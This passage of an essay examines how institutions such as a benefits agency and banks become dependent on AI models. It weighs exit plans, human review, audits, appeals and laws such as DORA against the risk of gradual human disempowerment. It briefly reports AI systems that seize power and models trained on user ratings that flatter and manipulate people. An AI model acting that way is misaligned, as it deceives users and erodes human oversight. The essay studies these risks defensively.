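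Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power, and mostly leaves aside how bad each outcome would be. But he notes that many systems with modest goals could together disenfranchise people without aiming to. His distinctions also apply to the automated country. If its citizens receive generous payments, they are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. The government may dominate them even if no AI system does.

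*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* goes further and argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI really serves human interests, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Refusing better help could then be a grave mistake. Claimants might well prefer a fair and accurate model to the forty assessors.

That defence requires every later version of the AI to be just as good. If one were not, people with no influence could do nothing about it, like the slave with the kind master. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, Christiano said that once people have delegated work to AI on a vast scale, they have no other options and eventually cannot reverse the change. If he is right, even a comfortable loss of influence would be a serious gamble. If people could still reverse the loss, it would be hard to call it an existential catastrophe.

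### How much of this has evidence?

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Good historical support, though nobody knows how much is due to need and how much to votes, law or habit |
| AI removes that need | Partial. AI does a growing share of some work, but most governments still rely heavily on taxes from people |
| Institutions then serve people less well | Comparisons with rentier states, which vary a good deal |
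| AI pursues existing bad incentives more effectively | Some. Training on users' ratings has produced flattery and, in experiments, manipulation |
| Each institution's decline weakens the others | Older cases, such as the tobacco industry's influence on both policy and culture, but no measurement of AI's effect |
| The loss becomes permanent | Conjecture |

An argument with several uncertain steps can still describe a risk worth taking seriously. The steps are not independent, so multiplying six guessed probabilities would not give a reliable estimate. For example, if AI removed most governments' need for taxpayers, the later steps would become more likely.

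The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is one of the few attempts to measure anything related, but it concerns individuals. They suggest a link to the larger argument through competition, since people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully independent AI agents. If such teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, they could still win the business, and important work would gradually drift away from what people want. The conversations cannot show whether this is happening, because they don't record which firms won customers or how those firms treated people afterwards.

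## What can an institution do to keep the influence limited?

A single institution can do a good deal to limit its own dependence on AI, though it can't stop a whole society from becoming dependent. Two of Emerson's ways of restoring balance, finding alternatives and needing the other party less, work even when the other party is an AI system with no motives. An institution can also try to match its trust in a system to the system's reliability.

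### Keeping a way out

For most institutions, the cheapest alternative to an AI model is another AI model. The benefits agency could send a tenth of its claims to a rival company's model, so that the rival is already installed and tested if the agency needs it. The agency would have to pay two suppliers and keep two systems working. The Pentagon's exit from Claude suggests that this preparation is useful, since the Pentagon had to keep using Claude for months while it certified and tested replacements.

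Having two suppliers protects an institution less if both run on the same cloud service. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* mentions a Google Cloud outage in October 2026 that affected several European financial firms for hours, and a 24-hour Microsoft outage the next month.

An agency's ability to move its work to a rival vendor depends partly on the contract terms it negotiated at the start. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases in a report published in April 2026. Officials told GAO that they often buy AI as a continuing service, which may leave them with little when the contract ends. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* describes a case where the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some of a mapping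 model's output with state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract.

The General Services Administration has since issued a standard clause for AI contracts. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that some people who had commented on the clause beforehand were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. Garland, writing when the clause was still a proposal, thought its data ownership terms were useful but not enough to let agencies move their AI systems between suppliers. He contrasts AI with email, which got an open standard in 1982, before any company was large enough to prevent one. AI has no equivalent standard, and he thinks nobody has yet defined what it would need to cover.

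An agency can keep its own copies of its documents and prompts, along with a few thousand past claims whose correct outcomes it has verified. If no supplier has seen these claims, the agency can use them to test within days whether a rival model is good enough. Preparing the claims takes skilled staff, so it is easier to do before those staff leave.

The agency can stop using AI for a task altogether only if it has people who can do the work, and it needs rehearsals to find out whether they can. One regional office might decide its claims without the model for one week each quarter, while managers record how long the work takes and what goes wrong. Claimants would wait longer that week, but the agency would learn roughly how disruptive it would be to stop using the model, which managers may have badly misjudged.

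Aviation provides some evidence on what to rehearse. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If assessors are similar, they may remember the procedure but be out of practice at judging claims, so a rehearsal should include difficult and unusual ones.

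### Limiting what the system may decide

The agency would also depend less on the model if it used the model for fewer decisions. For instance, it could automatically pay claims with high scores and have assessors read the rest, so that only a person could refuse a claim. If reading every claim would take forty assessors and a third of the claims have low scores, reading only those would take about fourteen.

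An institution can easily remove such limits later, as Australia's welfare department did when it stopped checking averaged incomes under Robodebt. Human review can also become a formality. An assessor who sees only low-scoring claims will soon expect each one to fail, so the agency should hide the scores and mix in some high-scoring claims. The evidence for limits comes mostly from cases like Robodebt, where removing a limit caused harm, and it doesn't show how much good limits do when they stay in place.

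### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The most common safeguard is to have a person review the system's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for this and found that people were mostly unable to do the review expected of them. The policies also made faulty systems look acceptable, because officials could point to the reviewer as a protection and the reviewer could take the blame when something went wrong. Green proposed that before using a system, agencies should have to show that it is appropriate to use at all and that their form of review works.

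Later studies mostly support his doubts, though they also suggest when review helps. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A reviewer who is worse than the model at judging most claims may therefore overrule it when it is right.

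An institution can also ask assessors to record a verdict before they see the model's score, which should help limit its influence. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. However, assessors who judge first have to read the whole file, so the model saves them much less time.

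Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors as the system becomes more accurate. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. An assessor checking a very accurate model is in a similar position, because almost every file she opens is fine. Airports deal with this by adding fake weapons to baggage X-ray images. The agency could likewise slip claims with deliberately wrong scores into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. This would cost little, and if a reviewer caught hardly any, that would be good evidence that the review was only nominal.

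### Error rates, audits and appeals

Managers can match their trust to a model's reliability only if they know how often it is wrong. Suppose two assessors independently decide 400 randomly chosen claims a month without seeing the model's scores. If they find that 20 scores were wrong, the model's true error rate is probably between about 3 and 7 per cent, assuming the assessors are right. But if only 1 claim in 20 involves back pain, the sample will contain about 20 back pain claims, too few to reveal a moderate problem. The agency should therefore sample less common types of claim more heavily. It should also publish wrong refusals separately from wrong payments.

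Publishing error rates can push suppliers to reduce them. An audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that face analysis software from three companies often misclassified darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the three companies had cut these errors by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the original audit had not named still had error rates of 22.5 and 31.4 per cent for this group. The comparison is small, but it suggests that naming companies had an effect. Publishing error rates may work less well for a benefits model that only one agency buys.

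Appeals can reveal errors that an audit misses, because the claimant knows facts that are not in the file. In many cases where a significant decision is fully automated, European data protection law gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An institution therefore can't always avoid these duties by having a person sign off on whatever the score suggests.

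Few people use their right to appeal. In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, an American scheme mainly for older people, fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment, according to KFF, a health research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of these refusals, and 81.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so we can't conclude that four in five refusals were wrong. Software didn't make all of these decisions either. But an agency that counted only successful appeals would miss most of its mistakes.

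A useful right of appeal has to give claimants the reasons for a refusal and access to someone with the time and authority to reverse it. Continuing to pay existing claimants while they appeal would also help, though the agency would lose some money on appeals that fail. If the agency published the results of appeals, other people with the same problem would learn of them, which didn't happen with the early tribunal rulings on Robodebt.

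### Exit plans for banks

Financial regulators have gone furthest in turning measures like these into law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to keep a register of all their contracts for digital services. Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives.

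Firms must also have exit strategies for these functions. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house, without disrupting their business or making the service worse for clients. They must test these plans sufficiently and review them periodically. The strategies must cover a decline in service quality as well as a complete failure, so a bank should prepare for an AI model that keeps running but makes worse decisions.

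DORA also lets European authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, the authorities choose these suppliers by considering how many firms rely on a supplier, how important those firms are, what they use it for and how hard it is to replace. They can then demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier has 60 days to say it will comply or explain why not. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. The authorities must consider whether this would disrupt the banks, so the threat is more credible if the banks' exit plans work.

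It is too early to tell how well DORA works. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, DORA's first year. About 29 per cent began with outside suppliers, and two-thirds caused little or no disruption. Without comparable figures from before DORA, nobody can tell whether it reduced the damage. The European Central Bank plans to review whether banks can keep critical functions going, or restore them, when a cloud supplier fails. This should be a better test than checking whether they have written a plan.

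Britain has a separate regime for critical third parties. The statute, in *Part XVIII Recognised investment exchanges, clearing houses, CSDs and other parties*, lets the Treasury designate a supplier only if it thinks a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The first four, designated in July 2026, were the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. They have to test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. Regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system,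 and financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

By early December 2026, neither regime had designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models and are subject to both regimes, but Britain designated them as cloud suppliers. Its regulators look at whether the service stays up, not whether a model's answers are right. CNA quotes Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank as expecting an AI firm to join the EU's list "sooner rather than later", though officials gave no timetable. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

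DORA already affects AI developers indirectly. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that banks must include terms on matters such as data portability, termination and audits in their supplier contracts. The European Supervisory Authorities are also adding AI-related risks to how they examine critical suppliers, according to their statement *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). The statement is mostly about cyberattacks, not about banks that trust a model too much.

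### Advice to US agencies

Neither law covers a benefits agency, so the agency has to rely on its own contracts and on official advice. ExecutiveGov reports some advice from a November 2026 summit in the Washington area, where two GAO officials and a supplier spoke.

Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, expected federal use of AI to slow over the next eight to ten months as introductory prices expired. He suggested that agencies could save money by running open-weight models on their own computers, and that building their own AI agents would make it easier to try different models. His colleague Nick Marinos recommended complete inventories of where agencies use AI. He also said people still need to be involved when agencies automate cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with the Agriculture Department official's complaint that cutbacks had made their involvement untenable.

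Justin Herman of Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, said contracts that charge only by use tend to increase use. He recommended fixed prices tied to results, partly to avoid dependence on a single model or vendor. A fixed price might well free an agency from a particular model, since the supplier could change models without charging more. But the agency would still depend on the supplier, which could be Cognition.

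Prices may also rise more gradually than Thomas feared. The General Services Administration (GSA) and OpenAI have agreed on a 50 per cent discount for 27 months, which the GSA expected to begin on 1 October 2026. Under the deal, OpenAI charges by use, which Herman warned against.

### What would help the benefits agency?

According to the earlier figures, the benefits agency would pay 400,000 to install a rival model and 12 million to return to human assessors. The measures affect these costs differently.

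| Measure | Cost of moving to another model | Cost of returning to people |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier for a tenth of claims | Much lower, because the rival is already running | Unchanged |
| Its own documents, prompts and verified claims | Lower, because it can test a rival quickly | Slightly lower, because new assessors can train on past claims |
| More assessors | Little change | Much lower, because there are fewer people to hire and more to train them |
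| Rehearsals | Lower if they include the rival model | Somewhat lower, and managers have a better estimate of it |
| Human decisions on all refusals | Little change | Lower, because the agency has to keep assessors |
| Audits and appeals | Little change | Little change, unless the agency hires assessors to do them |

Audits and appeals are still worth having, because managers can use them to judge when to stop using the model. They are much less useful if managers learn that the model is failing but can't act on it.

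Suppose an assessor costs 4,000 a month, and keeping ten more of them would reduce the cost of returning to human work from 12 million to 5 million. The ten would cost 40,000 a month, reducing the model's monthly saving from 100,000 to 60,000. Over the same 20 months, the agency would tolerate errors costing up to 60,000 + 5,000,000/20 = 310,000 a month, compared with 700,000 before. It would still be locked in, but much less so. The ten assessors could also do useful work, since sixteen in total would be enough to read every low-scoring claim.

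### Is spare capacity worth the money?

The ten assessors would cost 480,000 a year and save 7 million if the agency had to go back to human work. On money alone, they are worth keeping only if the chance of that is above about 7 per cent a year. Managers who think the chance is 2 per cent will regard the assessors as waste, and could reasonably say that the money should go to claimants.

Refusing a better system also harms people. If the agency handles 2,000 claims a month, and assessors get 1 in 10 wrong while the model gets 1 in 20 wrong, going back to the assessors would mean 100 more wrong decisions every month. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York court records to simulate bail decisions made with an algorithm. They estimated that it could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing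 crime. In practice, judges might not have followed the algorithm. But if the estimate is even half right, keeping the old method has put many people in jail unnecessarily.

This is a strong argument against rejecting AI, but a weaker one against keeping the ability to stop using it. The agency can use the model for most claims and still employ sixteen assessors, whose own decisions would help to show whether the model was still the better option. The precautions should depend on what is at stake. A tool that summarises meetings, for example, has little need for an exit plan.

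The 7 per cent figure also leaves out claimants' losses, so an agency that looks only at its own budget will tend to keep too few assessors. Competition makes this worse for private firms, because a firm that keeps spare staff has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. A law like DORA reduces this disadvantage by making competing firms plan for the same failures, although a regulator still has to check that their plans would work.
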